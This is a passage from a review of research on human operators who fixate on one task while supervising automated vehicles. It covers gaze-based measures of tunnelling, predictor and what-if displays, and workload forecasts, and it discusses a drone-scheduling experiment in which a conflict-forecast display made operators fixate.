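A researcher can truly surprise each participant only once, because a pilot who has met one unexpected truck watches for others. Most experiments therefore get one useful observation per person, so the miss rates are imprecise. The highest miss rate by phase of flight, 50 percent during departure, came from one study of eight pilots. If each pilot met one event, then four of the eight missed it, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 84 percent. To estimate a rate of 32 percent to within five points either way, a researcher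 would need to surprise about 330 pilots.

Researchers also learn little about an individual pilot from a single observation. A miss rate of 32 percent could mean that about a third of pilots miss nearly everything unexpected, or that every pilot misses about a third of such events. Researchers cannot tell which is true by testing each pilot on one event. Training or selecting pilots might help in the first case, while the display would need to change in the second.

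Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, analysed an experiment that shows both problems. Sixty people landed a simulated aircraft, 20 each under full automation, partial automation and manual control. Just before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway and kept moving for about ten seconds. Twelve people missed it under full automation, four under partial automation and eight under manual control. Only the difference between full and partial automation was statistically significant, and even there the confidence intervals for the miss rates overlap (36 to 81 percent for full automation, 6 to 44 percent for partial).

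The people using full automation missed the truck most often, though they rated their workload lowest. Kennedy had expected this, because people who only monitor a reliable system tend to become complacent or let their minds wander. Those flying manually may have missed the truck because they were too busy. Both kinds of miss look the same in the data, but an interface that reduced workload to help the manual group might make the problem worse for people using full automation.

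Because surprises are so hard to study, Wickens and colleagues also tried to calculate miss rates. They extended SEEV, the model of where people look, to predict whether someone will notice an event. The simulated eye moves twice a second, and an event counts as missed if the gaze does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. Across six conditions from the pooled studies, predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73, and every prediction fell within 14 percentage points of the observed rate.

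The researchers then applied the model to procedures that airlines had not yet adopted. It predicted that a pilot who had to keep clear of other aircraft by watching a traffic display would miss 52 percent of first surprises outside the window. The figure rose to 83 percent when the pilot also had to deal with an engine failure, which the researchers represented by narrowing the simulated field of view. These predictions are useful for choosing which procedures to test, but they depend on the 7.5-second limit, which the researchers chose only because it fitted the data best.

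### Measures of gaze

An eye tracker can track an operator's gaze continuously, so a researcher can look for fixation without waiting for an unexpected event. The simplest measure is the time the operator spends looking at one area of interest. Researchers usually report it as a percentage of the session, which doesn't show how long each look lasted. Suppose two operators each look at drone 3's panel for 60 percent of a five-minute session, one in 60 looks of three seconds each and the other in a single look of three minutes. Only the second has left the other drones unwatched for three minutes straight.

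Other measures separate the two. The number of areas scanned shows how widely an operator looks in a given period, and the switching rate is how often her gaze moves between areas. Mumaw and Billman also describe neglect latency, the time between one look at an area and the next, which is the closest of these measures to the idea of fixation as neglect.

Gaze entropy measures how evenly an operator spreads her looks:

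H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of gaze fixations that fall on area i. An operator who divides her fixations equally among four areas scores 2 bits. If 97 percent fall on one area and 1 percent on each of the others, she scores about 0.24 bits. A related measure, gaze transition entropy, measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one. An operator who always checks the drones in the same order has low transition entropy even though she neglects none of them.

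### An algorithm for a robot operator

Most of these measures require someone to mark the areas on the screen first, and to mark them again when the layout changes. In *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of tunnelling in eye movements themselves, a method that would work on any interface.

Their algorithm processes the eye tracker's readings one by one. If the tracker can't find the eye, the algorithm records a blink. Otherwise it opens a block at that position and adds the readings that follow, as long as they lie within one degree of the first, horizontally and vertically. When the gaze leaves this square, the algorithm checks how fast the gaze moved. It treats a speed of up to 30 degrees per second as the eye following a moving object, so it continues the block and moves the square to the new position. A faster movement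 closes the block.

The algorithm then classifies each block by its length. A block shorter than 100 milliseconds counts as part of a saccade, a rapid jump of the eye. Gaze fixations of up to 240 milliseconds are "involuntary", too short for more than a quick search. Those over 320 milliseconds are "voluntary", long enough to take in information, and those in between are "undetermined". The algorithm then calculates the share of time the eye spends in each state over a moving window.

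Regis and colleagues tested the measures on people supervising a ground robot whose battery ran low while they were busy identifying a target. Twelve people received ordinary alerts, and eight of them tunneled on the target. Another eleven received a stronger alert that briefly replaced the video, and all of them noticed the problem. After the battery alert, the group with ordinary alerts moved their eyes more slowly, and the two groups also differed in the time they spent in involuntary and undetermined gaze fixations. The time spent in saccades and the ratio of gaze fixations to saccades did not differ significantly. Voluntary gaze fixations gave a weaker result (p = 0.03), which the researchers did not count as significant.

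It is doubtful that these three measures detect tunneling. The experiment compared the two kinds of alert, and four of the twelve people with ordinary alerts had not tunneled. The stronger alert also removed the video for a second and replaced it with text, which would make anyone's eyes move. The measures may therefore have detected a reaction to the alert. A better test would compare people who tunneled with people who didn't, all with the same alert, but the group with ordinary alerts had only eight people who tunneled and four who didn't.

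The significance of undetermined gaze fixations is also puzzling, because the category was meant only as a buffer between the other two. The eye tracker took a reading every 40 milliseconds, so the category is only two readings wide, and a small timing error could move a gaze fixation into or out of it. Regis and colleagues suspected that the time limits they had taken from earlier work did not suit this task.

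### The ten-second rule

Ayala, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty*, used a much simpler rule for pilots. They calculated the proportion of gaze fixations that fell inside the cockpit, rather than outside it, during a sliding ten-second window. When that proportion fell to zero, meaning the pilot had looked only outside for at least ten seconds, they recorded a bout of "cognitive tunneling". The window length is a practical choice. Earlier work had started with an arbitrary 30 seconds, which was too coarse to show how gaze alternated between inside and outside.

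Twenty-four licensed pilots, all with fewer than 300 flying hours, each made eight simulated landings, four in still air and four in strong wind. The number of bouts rose from 1.07 per landing in still air to 1.69 in wind, and the total time in bouts rose from 18 to 28 seconds. Pilots with fewer flying hours had more bouts in the windy landings.

Much of this increase may reflect longer landings, which took an average of 176 seconds in still air and 244 in wind. Bouts filled about 10 percent of that time in still air and 11 percent in wind. The wind also slowed the final approach in particular, when pilots have most reason to look at the runway.

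The pilots also controlled the aircraft better in the windy landings. Their average airspeed error fell from 12.5 to 9.2 knots, and they touched down more gently. Ayala and colleagues suggest that the pilots tried harder, or that the headwind on the final approach made the aircraft easier to control. The bouts of tunneling were not associated with worse flying, but the experiment did not test whether a pilot in the middle of one would have missed a warning inside the cockpit, where the harm from tunneling would have appeared.

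Both kinds of gaze entropy rose in wind on the final approach, which suggests that the pilots were looking more widely and less predictably. By this measure they tunneled less, although by another they tunneled more. The two results are compatible because a pilot can scan actively for most of a landing and still spend one long stretch looking outside. Reporting only one of the measures would have been misleading.

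The ten-second rule is easy to understand and check, while the eye-movement measures of Regis and colleagues need no map of the screen. Neither method accounts for what the operator should be looking at. If the operator of five drones read drone 3's panel for twelve seconds, a ten-second rule applied to each panel would flag her, even if nothing else needed attention. If the rule were instead applied separately to drone 3's map, camera and battery gauge, she could switch among them for ten minutes without being flagged, while drone 5 waited for permission to cross a flight path.

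### Looking without noticing

All these measures depend on the assumption that people attend to what they look at. Mumaw and Billman describe a simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots that shows how this assumption can fail. The researchers put a Boeing 747's autopilot into a mode that would not start the descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure that the correct mode was set. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display that showed the wrong mode and did nothing about it. An eye tracker would have recorded all nine as having checked the mode. They may not have taken in what they saw, or they may not have understood what the mode would do. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

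An eye tracker records where an operator looks, which can differ from what she is attending to. She can look at a display while thinking about a radio message or a holiday, so the tracker can miss a fixation when her gaze keeps moving but her mind stays on one problem. She can also notice a moving needle or a colleague's gesture through peripheral vision. People often look straight at such things afterwards, but the tracker does not record what prompted them. It can therefore suggest a fixation when the operator is aware of more than she looks at.

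Kennedy reviews several studies of inattentional blindness in which people who noticed an unexpected object had looked at it for no longer than people who missed it. Kennedy therefore measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. Among the 50 people with usable recordings, those with larger pupils were more likely to report the truck.

This result does not show that pupil size can predict a miss, despite the dissertation's title. Kennedy measured pupil size during the eight seconds after the truck began to move, to capture any response to seeing it. People who saw a truck on their runway may have had larger pupils because they saw it. A warning system would need a difference that appears before the event.

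Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots say to each other and whether they understand the display. They suggest that an appropriate action may be the best evidence of awareness, because a pilot who corrects a wrong mode has very probably noticed and understood it. Supervisors of autonomous vehicles act much less often than pilots, and when everything is running normally, an attentive supervisor and an absent-minded one may both do nothing. Researchers therefore have to build events into the test that call for a response.

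### Measuring awareness from the body

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking questions about what was on it. They can't do this to an operator who is supervising real drones. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) tested whether sensors on the body could estimate situation awareness without the interruption.

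Thirty-one people worked on a set of four simulated flight tasks for 24 minutes. They wore sensors that measured the brain's electrical activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. At each of 12 pauses in the simulation, they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. A perception question might be whether a pump was on, a comprehension question whether a fuel tank was filling, and a projection question whether the tank would fall below its limit within 30 seconds.

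The researchers built statistical models on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest, using a score called Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The basic models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. A second method, which combined separate predictions from each sensor, raised the total to 0.41 and comprehension to 0.29. With only brain activity and eye tracking, the total was 0.48. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the recordings, none of 50 attempts scored as high as the real data.

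The signals carry some information about awareness, but not much. With a Q² of 0.36, the typical error is 80 percent as large as the error from always guessing the average (√(1 − 0.36) = 0.8). Smith and colleagues say the models may not yet be useful for intervening in real operations.

The models probably performed better in this test than they would in practice, because of how the test was designed. Data from every participant appeared in both the training and test sets, so the results do not show how well a model would work for a new operator. The researchers also averaged each awareness score with the ones before and after it. Neighbouring scores therefore shared two of their three periods, and some of that information could pass from the training data to the test data. Shuffling the answers would not reveal this, because it also separates neighbouring scores.

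The averaging makes fixation harder to detect. Each score covers about six minutes, so a supervisor could neglect a drone for one minute without changing the score much. The score also combines all the tasks, so a supervisor absorbed in drone 3 might answer every question about it correctly and appear moderately aware of the situation while knowing nothing about drone 5.

### Asking operators why they looked

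*Attune* instead asked people to explain their own gaze. Twelve novices watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots, each with three camera views, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. For each person, the software then selected 10 to 13 moments from the last five minutes when their gaze had moved between views. It replayed each moment, and the participant explained why they had left one view for the other, whether the shift was deliberate or a reaction, and how clearly they remembered it. Language models grouped the explanations into patterns, which the participant could correct.

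Participants also explained why they had shifted their gaze, which an eye tracker cannot record. One person looked across "to check how Robot 2 was doing", while another had seen a bottle-like object and wanted to verify it. Participants tended to look over at a robot when it was handling something with precision, and less often when it was driving or idle. Several people discovered habits they had not known about, such as losing interest when a scene became predictable.

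However, people may invent reasons for where they looked. Several participants said that knowing how the clip ended made it hard to separate what they remembered from what they had worked out afterwards, and one worried that the replay made them "fake remember". This resembles the hindsight problem in accident inquiries, except that here people are reconstructing their own thoughts. Participants also had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked.

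Attune is better suited to explaining why people move their attention than why they fail to, because it samples shifts of gaze and so captures a long fixation only when it ends. The software deliberately includes a few shifts that followed an especially long look at one view, and asking participants about those might reveal why they kept looking. But the study had no standard for where participants should have been looking, so it could not determine whether any of those looks was too long.

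### How often does it happen outside the laboratory?

There seems to be no reliable figure for how often supervisors fixate in everyday work. Wickens and colleagues found very few real-world data even on missed events, because exposing pilots to such events in actual flight is difficult and unsafe. Accident records show that fixation happens, but they leave out cases where it did no harm.

The simulator rates apply only once something unexpected has occurred. If such an event occurs on one flight in 10,000 and operators miss 32 percent of them, a company that makes 1,000 drone flights a day would have about one missed event a month. If the event occurred on one flight in 100, the company would have about three missed events a day. The true number would probably be lower than three, because operators would come to expect the event, and pilots in the pooled studies missed fewer events after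 the first.

Even the 32 percent may not apply to real work. Many of the pooled experiments used a single pilot, and Hooey and colleagues expect that a crew of two would miss less. Participants may also watch more carefully than usual because they suspect that the researcher has planned something. The first effect would make the real rate lower and the second would make it higher, and nobody knows which is larger. A person supervising five drones alone has no second crew member to notice what they miss, and the share of misses that come from staying too long with one drone is unknown.

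## What can an interface predict, and how could that prevent fixation?

Software can often use a drone's battery charge, speed and route to calculate when the drone will next need its operator. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes three ways to give operators such information: a display of each robot's status and plans, a warning of a critical event, and a computed recommendation about which robot to attend to. The paper sorts these aids by how strongly each directs the operator. Sorting them by what the software forecasts is more useful for understanding fixation, because people stay too long with a task for different reasons.

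| What the software forecasts | What it computes | What the operator sees | How this could counter fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future state of a vehicle | Position, altitude or charge some time ahead | A projected path, or a countdown to an event | She expects drone 5's problem, so she has a reason to look |
| The result of a possible action | The state that would follow a given command | A trial path beside the current one | She finds a remedy for drone 3 sooner |
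| Future demands on the operator | When tasks will fall due and how long they will take | A timeline or a graph of workload | She sees what staying with drone 3 will cost, and need not remember postponed tasks |
| A likely lapse by the operator | The chance that she will overlook an event | A cue on the neglected item | She gets a reminder when she seems to need one |

### Predictor displays for slow vehicles

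The predictor display is the oldest of these aids, and engineers developed it for vehicles that respond slowly to their controls. Warner's *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (1969) traces the idea to Ziebolz and Paynter in 1953 and credits Kelley with advancing it from 1960 onward, partly through work on submarines.

A submarine is hard to steer by its depth gauge because it may go on gathering speed long after the helmsman has moved the controls. Suppose it is 100 metres down and sinking at 0.5 metres per second, and that this rate increases by 0.01 metres per second every second. Its depth after h seconds is

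depth = 100 + 0.5h + ½ × 0.01h²

which gives 148 metres after a minute. A helmsman who went by the current rate of sinking alone would expect 130.

In Ziebolz and Paynter's method, a computer takes the vehicle's present state, runs a model of its motion much faster than real time and draws the predicted path. It then repeats the process from the vehicle's new state. The predicted path depends on how the model treats the controls. The simplest version leaves them where they are, while others include changes the operator might make. Among the simple versions that include changes, Kelley found an advantage on the submarine task in returning the controls to neutral after a short delay. A supervisor needs a version that also models the autopilot when it is in control.

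Warner tested prediction on a simpler system, an object that keeps moving until something pushes it the other way. Operators had to bring it to a target as quickly as possible, which meant reversing the push at the right moment. With a predicted path on the screen, they timed the reversal about equally accurately however the system behaved. Without one, their performance varied more and generally got worse the further ahead they had to predict in their heads. Warner compares this to throwing a ball at a target, where people throw hard partly because a shorter flight leaves them less to predict.

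Later work on vessels supports the same conclusion. Kraiss (1981), in *A Display Design and Evaluation Study Using Task Network Models*, compared two sets of submarine instruments, first in a mathematical model and then in a simulator, and found that the set with prediction was better. *Predictive displays for survey vessels* describes a display for inexperienced helmsmen, who tend to oversteer because the boat turns some time after the rudder moves. The display shows the boat's future position as a symbol, and the helmsman steers to keep that symbol on the planned route.

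In all these studies, one person controls one vehicle, so they cannot show whether prediction prevents neglect of a second one. They do suggest how it might help. An operator whose display shows where drone 3 is heading doesn't have to keep watching the drone to work that out, so she may return to the others sooner.

### Projected paths in automated driving

The driver of an automated car is closer to a drone supervisor, because the car steers itself and the driver has to notice when it is about to go wrong. *Improvement of driver active interventions during automated driving by displaying trajectory pointers* (2024), a simulator study with 48 participants, compared a display that constantly showed the car's future position with one that notified the driver only when the planned path changed. It reports that the pointers improved drivers' interventions.

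There is good reason to expect this, because a car that fails to detect an obstacle does not change its path, so a driver who relies on notices of change gets no warning. A driver with the constant display can see the obstacle on the road and see that the car's projected path runs into it. A drone operator often has no such independent view. If the software hasn't detected drone 3's failing motor, its forecast of the drone's arrival will be wrong, and she may have nothing to compare it with.

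*Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* reports an online simulation in which participants thought aloud during automated drives. Information about what was coming helped them understand changes without overloading them or making them rely too much on the car. It worked best when combined with information about the automation's reliability. However, people who can explain a display while watching it may still fail to look at it when something else absorbs them. In a doctoral thesis, He (2020) found that distraction made both novice and experienced drivers less likely to act ahead of events, in both automated and ordinary cars. The crew of Flight 401 overlooked their working altimeters, and they might also have missed a predicted altitude on the same panel.

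Many driving displays also predict events that are easy to foresee. *The Effects of a Predictive HMI and Different Transition Frequencies* (Hecht, Kratzert and Bengler, 2020) describes a shift in research from sudden takeovers to predictable ones, where the car can tell the driver well in advance that they will have to take control. Marx and colleagues, for instance, tested four ways of predicting how long automated driving would last, showing each of 41 drivers only one. Such a display could stop a driver from being absorbed in a film as a motorway exit approaches, but it does not help with an obstacle that the car has not detected.

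### Trying an action before taking it

A what-if display forecasts the result of a command before the operator gives it. Warner's term for this is exploratory prediction. The operator tries a control setting on the model and sends it to the vehicle only when satisfied with the predicted result. With an ordinary predictor display, the operator can explore only by moving the real controls, which also moves the vehicle.

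The benefit of basing predictions on hypothetical rather than actual control settings depends on how much fuel or other resources operators use when they explore with the real vehicle. In a rendezvous task that Warner describes, McCoy and Frost found that operators used 16 to 30 percent less fuel when the predictions came from hypothetical settings. Warner's own participants did almost equally well with either kind of prediction, provided they had enough time to decide.

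Suppose drone 3 has to land early and the operator can choose among three sites. Without a what-if display, she might send it towards the nearest, watch the battery for half a minute, change her mind and try another. The display would let her see at once that the drone would reach the first site with 4 percent of its charge left, the second with 11 percent, and the third not at all. If this cuts her time with the drone from 90 seconds to 30, she can return to the other four a minute sooner.

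She may also be looking in the wrong place because she still blames the wind. Software can test that belief by comparing a prediction with what happens. Sheridan (1983), in *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload In Flight Management*, summarises a study by Hasan in which separate models of an aircraft's parts ran alongside the simulated aircraft. Each model received the measured inputs to its part and predicted the output, so a large gap between prediction and measurement pointed to the faulty part. People diagnosed faults significantly better with these separate models than with one model of the whole aircraft. For drone 3, a gap in the motor's model alone would be evidence against wind as the cause, and she would find it harder to explain away than another late arrival.

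Crandall and colleagues extended the what-if idea to the operator's attention. Their simulation of a robot team has four parts: how a robot's state changes while the operator works with it, how it changes while she leaves it alone, how long she takes to pick the next robot, and which one she picks. They changed only the last part and reran the simulation to estimate how the team would have done if she had chosen differently. The estimate can be wrong if picking robots in a different order also changes the other three parts. They concluded that such predictions should guide operators but not dictate to them, because small changes in the situation can make the model much less accurate.

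### Forecasting demands on the operator

Air traffic controllers have software that forecasts when aircraft will need to land. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes a tool that assigns each aircraft a scheduled arrival time at a point such as the runway threshold. A controller who sees six aircraft due within a few minutes can slow some of them while there is still room to do so.

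People who lack such a forecast can overload themselves. Crandall and colleagues gave 16 people the eight-minute maze task that Crandall and Cummings had used to test fan-out. Those with eight robots sent an average of more than six into the maze during the first minute. In the last minute, they had to turn robots round before the robots had collected anything, and many robots did not get out in time. Only three people avoided this by leaving some robots unused. A forecast of the eighth minute's workload might have led more people to do the same.

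Pilots seem to benefit from knowing what is coming. *Strategic Task Management*, a chapter of a National Research Council book on sudden changes in workload, describes a helicopter-simulator experiment by Segal and Wickens. Pilots who received reliable information about coming changes in workload did better on many of their tasks. But the pilots in the experiment did not use the chance to move minor tasks out of busy periods, and tended to put them off. The benefit may therefore have come from being ready for the work rather than from rescheduling it, and if a display leaves the rescheduling to operators, they may not do it.

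In *Preview and Practice*, Andre, Heers and colleagues (1993) gave seven pilots a preview of future workload and seven others none. They found signs of both large-scale and small-scale scheduling. The preview included practice as well as written instructions, so the design cannot separate the effect of knowing what will happen from the effect of having done it before.

Software that predicts workload also needs a sensible measure of it. In a study by Daryanian that Sheridan summarises, three people compared 27 versions of a computer task. Their ratings of mental workload depended on how often new tasks arrived, but not on how fast deadlines approached or how long tasks took. In another experiment, ratings rose with the amount of work as long as people could keep up, then fell once they could not. Sheridan suggests that they had become less concerned as their performance got worse. A system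 that relied on operators' own ratings might therefore classify an overwhelmed operator as comfortable.

### Planning ahead when busy

That second experiment was part of Thomas Sheridan and M. Kamil Tulga's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how far ahead people plan. In *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, they showed three people blocks that moved across a screen towards a deadline. Each block represented a task, and its height showed the task's importance and its width the work left to do. A person worked on a block by holding a cursor level with it. In nearly every version of the experiment, a block that reached the deadline unfinished earned nothing.

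The screen previewed every task that had arrived. In the basic version, each block needed five seconds of work and took 50 seconds to reach the deadline. Enough blocks arrived to keep a person busy 75 percent of the time, and the three people earned an average of 93 percent of the available points. When blocks arrived a third more often, which left no spare time, they earned 80 percent. When each block needed twice as much work, they earned 65 percent.

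Sheridan and Tulga then wrote a program that planned the best order for all the blocks on the screen, carried out the first step and planned again whenever a new block appeared. They could make it discount the points from later steps. The program did best with no discount when all the blocks were there from the start, but sometimes did slightly better with a small discount when new ones kept arriving.

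A discount can help because a plan based on the visible tasks ignores those still to come. Suppose a minor task worth 2 points must start now or never, and an important one worth 10 can start now or in ten seconds. Each takes ten seconds. Starting with the minor task earns 12 points, and starting with the important one earns 10. But another 10-point task may appear after ten seconds and need attention at once. Starting with the minor task would then still earn 12, because there would be time for only one of the important tasks, while starting with the important task would earn 20. If the chance of a new task is p, starting with the important one earns 10 + 10p points on average, which is more than 12 when p is above 20 percent.

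Sheridan and Tulga inferred from a simulation that someone with a lot to do, little time and new tasks constantly arriving should not plan too far ahead. In *Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control*, Tulga and Sheridan (1980) added an estimate of future tasks to the simulation and found that it fitted people's choices reasonably well. According to *Strategic Task Management*, their work also showed that human anticipation falls short when there are too many tasks. So people seem to plan less far ahead as workload rises, even when they can see every waiting task. Some of this may be good judgement, since long plans are easily disrupted when new work keeps arriving. It becomes a problem when an operator stops looking ahead at tasks whose deadlines she can already see.

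### Why separate countdowns can mislead

Suppose three drones each have a task for the operator, who can do only one at a time. Task A is due in 90 seconds and takes 20, task B is due in 60 and takes 45, and task C is due in 40 and takes 10.

| Task | Longest wait, taken singly | Finished after, if she starts now in the order C, B, A | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 s | 10 s | 30 s |
| B | 15 s | 55 s | 5 s |
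| A | 70 s | 75 s | 15 s |

Considered separately, B looks the most urgent because it can wait only 15 seconds. But if she starts with B, she finishes it after 45 seconds, and C is due at 40 seconds. If she does A before B, she finishes B after 65 seconds at the earliest, which is too late. Only the order C, B, A works, and she must start within five seconds.

Software can find this limit by putting the tasks in order of deadline and adding up their durations. If dₖ is the deadline of the kth task and tᵢ the duration of the ith, then

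latest start = min over k of (dₖ − (t₁ + … + tₖ))

Here that is five seconds, the smallest of 40 − 10, 60 − 55 and 90 − 75. Sorting by deadline is enough when every task is available from the start and the operator finishes each before starting the next, because this order meets all the deadlines if any order can.

If she spends ten more seconds on something else, separate countdowns would still show another 60 seconds for A, 5 for B and 20 for C, but she could no longer finish all three tasks. A joint forecast would have shown her the five-second limit, for instance by laying the tasks end to end on a timeline and marking B's deadline just after the point where B would finish. The forecast can also help her decide what to give up. Dropping C would save B, but dropping A would not, because A comes last.

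Switching time tightens the limit further. If she needs two seconds to turn to each task, she loses four seconds before she finishes B, so the five seconds shrink to one.

A busy operator is unlikely to do this arithmetic, so it makes sense for the software to do it. But showing her the whole result may not be best. In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee (2007) found that operators performed better with recommendations about part of a schedule than about all of it.

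### Postponed tasks and likely lapses

In Sheridan and Tulga's experiments, each block stayed on the screen until someone finished it or it expired. Real tasks often have no such visible reminder. *Executive Control* describes a 1987 accident in Detroit in which pilots interrupted their preparations for take-off to answer air traffic control. When they returned to the checklist, they missed the step for setting the flaps, and more than 100 people died in the crash. People are especially likely to miss or delay a task that nothing announces, such as turning down the heat before a pot boils over.

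A timeline can keep a postponed task on screen until it is due. If the operator puts off drone 2's battery check for six minutes, the check moves along the timeline towards the present, so she doesn't have to remember it while she works on drone 3. The same display could record the tests she has already run on drone 3, which would make it easier for her to leave a diagnosis half finished.

Software can also forecast the operator's own performance. *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* (Stevens, Fisher and Frame, 2023) describes models that predict how well each member of a team will perform and test what would happen if someone had one fewer task. A system for a lone supervisor might estimate the chance that she will overlook a particular drone, and flash that drone's symbol only when the chance is high.

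### How error grows with the prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches. Forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens, at a rate that depends on the source of the error. If the software misjudges a drone's speed by 0.5 metres per second, the predicted position is 5 metres out after ten seconds and 150 metres out after five minutes. If it misjudges a constant acceleration by 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error grows with the square of the time, from half a metre after ten seconds to 450 metres after five minutes. Random shifts partly cancel out, so the uncertainty they cause grows only with the square root of the time. If independent gusts give the position a standard deviation of 5 metres after ten seconds, the standard deviation will be about 27 metres after five minutes.

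The uncertainty in a predicted time also shrinks as the event approaches. A battery at 30 percent charge that drains at 2 percent a minute will be empty in 15 minutes. If the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 percent, it will be empty in 12.5 to 18.75 minutes. Once the charge is down to 10 percent, the range is 4.2 to 6.25 minutes.

Errors in predicted task durations accumulate over a schedule. In the three-task example, suppose each duration has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. If the operator does C and then B, her finish time has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 seconds. Even if she starts at once, she has about a 19 percent chance of finishing B late, and the chance rises to 50 percent if she waits until the five-second limit.

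Imperfect forecasts can still be useful. Warner cites experiments by Bernotat and by Kelley in which even inaccurate predictions improved control compared with none, though Kelley noted that a less accurate model had a shorter useful horizon and took people longer to learn. Distant forecasts also need less precision, since an operator can plan around a battery that will run out in "about a quarter of an hour".

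The horizon must at least give her time to act. If a repair to drone 5 takes 45 seconds and she needs another 30 to finish with drone 3, a forecast that reaches only a minute ahead will come too late unless she interrupts her work on drone 3. Beyond that minimum, Warner recommends a horizon roughly proportional to the system's response time, because a path longer than that adds useless and distracting information. When Kelley let people set the horizon on the submarine task, they shortened it as the vessel went faster, perhaps because they cared more about distance than time.

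An operator who sees only "15 minutes" on one drone's panel and "5 minutes" on another's cannot tell that the first figure is less certain. In a drone-scheduling experiment, Cummings and Mitchell found that operators tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty.

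## Do displays of future events reduce fixation or cause it?

Cummings and colleagues describe two experiments in their 2007 paper on drone schedules. The operators who treated all probabilities alike took part in the first. Some of them had a display that forecast busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. When the work became hard, these operators unexpectedly did worse than people with a plain timeline. The second experiment tested a redesigned display.

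### A timeline that highlighted conflicts

This was the four-drone experiment in which Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones wait for their operator. In each session, the drones had 19 targets to destroy. They flew themselves, but the operator had to arm and fire each weapon within a 30-second period at the target. For some targets, the drone then photographed the damage. The plan changed during the mission, for instance when a new target or danger zone appeared, and changed more often in the harder of the two sessions. One screen showed a map and the other the schedule.

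If two targets were due close together, the operator could ask a simulated commander to delay one of them. A request made 15 minutes ahead almost always succeeded, and one made just before the deadline never did. Participants knew this and could ask as often as they liked.

One group had a timeline of each drone's next 15 minutes, colour-coded by activity. Another group had the same timeline plus a forecast of conflicts, meaning periods when two or more drones would be arming, firing or photographing at once. The software dimmed the rest of the timeline so that the conflicts stood out, and a box at the side recommended a target to delay. The researchers expected this display to work better because it did some of the planning, and Tulga and Sheridan had found that people plan less far ahead when they are busy.

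The two groups did about equally well in the easier session, but the group with the forecast scored significantly lower in the harder one (p = 0.027).

These operators had requested more than twice as many delays on average as people without automated support, according to *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010). They often kept asking for one particular delay until they got it, while other drones waited. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the fullest account of the experiment, adds that participants often kept asking until the last possible moment, although they could have given up the target and helped the drone reach its later ones on time. Cummings and colleagues call this a fixation on the future. It fits the definition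 of a fixation error because the operators had the waiting drones on their screens the whole time.

### Why the forecast held people's attention

The display drew more attention to conflicts than to late arrivals, which were more serious. A conflict meant only that the operator would be busy, and she might still manage both targets. A late arrival meant that a drone would reach its target after the firing period, so a miss was certain unless she acted. The timeline highlighted conflicts but showed a late arrival only as a small black marker that did not line up with a coloured block. In terms of SEEV, a model of where people look, the highlighting made the lower-value items the most salient.

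Cummings and colleagues think the problem then reinforced itself. Highlighted conflicts led operators to request delays, the requests added to their workload, and the heavier workload made them rely more on whatever stood out. A delay could also create a new conflict or make the drone late for another target, and the display did not show this in advance. An operator who followed every recommendation might therefore always have more conflicts to fix.

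The forecast probably exaggerated the problem as well. Under the simulation's rules, a drone took 45 seconds to photograph a target and needed no help from the operator, but the algorithm still counted that time as work for the operator. For a target that required photographs, this was 45 of the 75 seconds that could conflict with another drone's schedule.

Operators also could not see how uncertain a forecast was. Predictions for the next five minutes were fairly reliable and those for 15 minutes ahead were much less so, but the highlighting looked the same for both. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that operators allowed for the difference in reliability when workload was low but not when it was high. The rules for delays made this harder, because a request for a delay was most likely to succeed if made far in advance,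 when the conflict was least certain to happen.

Finally, participants lacked a good stopping rule, a way of deciding when a plan is good enough or no longer worth improving. Suppose that the chance of approval falls steadily from 100 percent at 15 minutes before the deadline to zero at the deadline, and that each request takes ten seconds. Ten minutes ahead, a request has a 67 percent chance of success, so it is reasonable to ask again after a refusal. One minute ahead, the chance is below 7 percent, and an operator who asked every ten seconds from then on would have only a 21 percent chance of getting the delay. If leaving the other three drones for that minute carried more than a 21 percent chance of missing an equally valuable target, she would do better to stop asking. But each request seems to carry little risk when she makes it, and the display does not show her the total risk.

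Mitchell and colleagues reconstruct two sessions in which an operator gave up on one drone. In the first, an overloaded operator became confused about a drone's route, tried several wrong ones and then left the drone circling for more than seven minutes. That drone missed its three remaining targets, but he kept two of the other drones close to their planned paths. In the second, the operator tried to keep all four drones going and did badly with all of them. His performance improved only after he stopped trying to hit targets with one drone. Two sessions are weak evidence, but in these, abandoning one drone worked better than trying to save them all.

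### Three people per display

The p-value makes the result look firmer than it is, because each of the four displays was tested with only three of the 12 participants. The other two displays were a table of times and a timeline with automatic arming and firing that the operator could veto.

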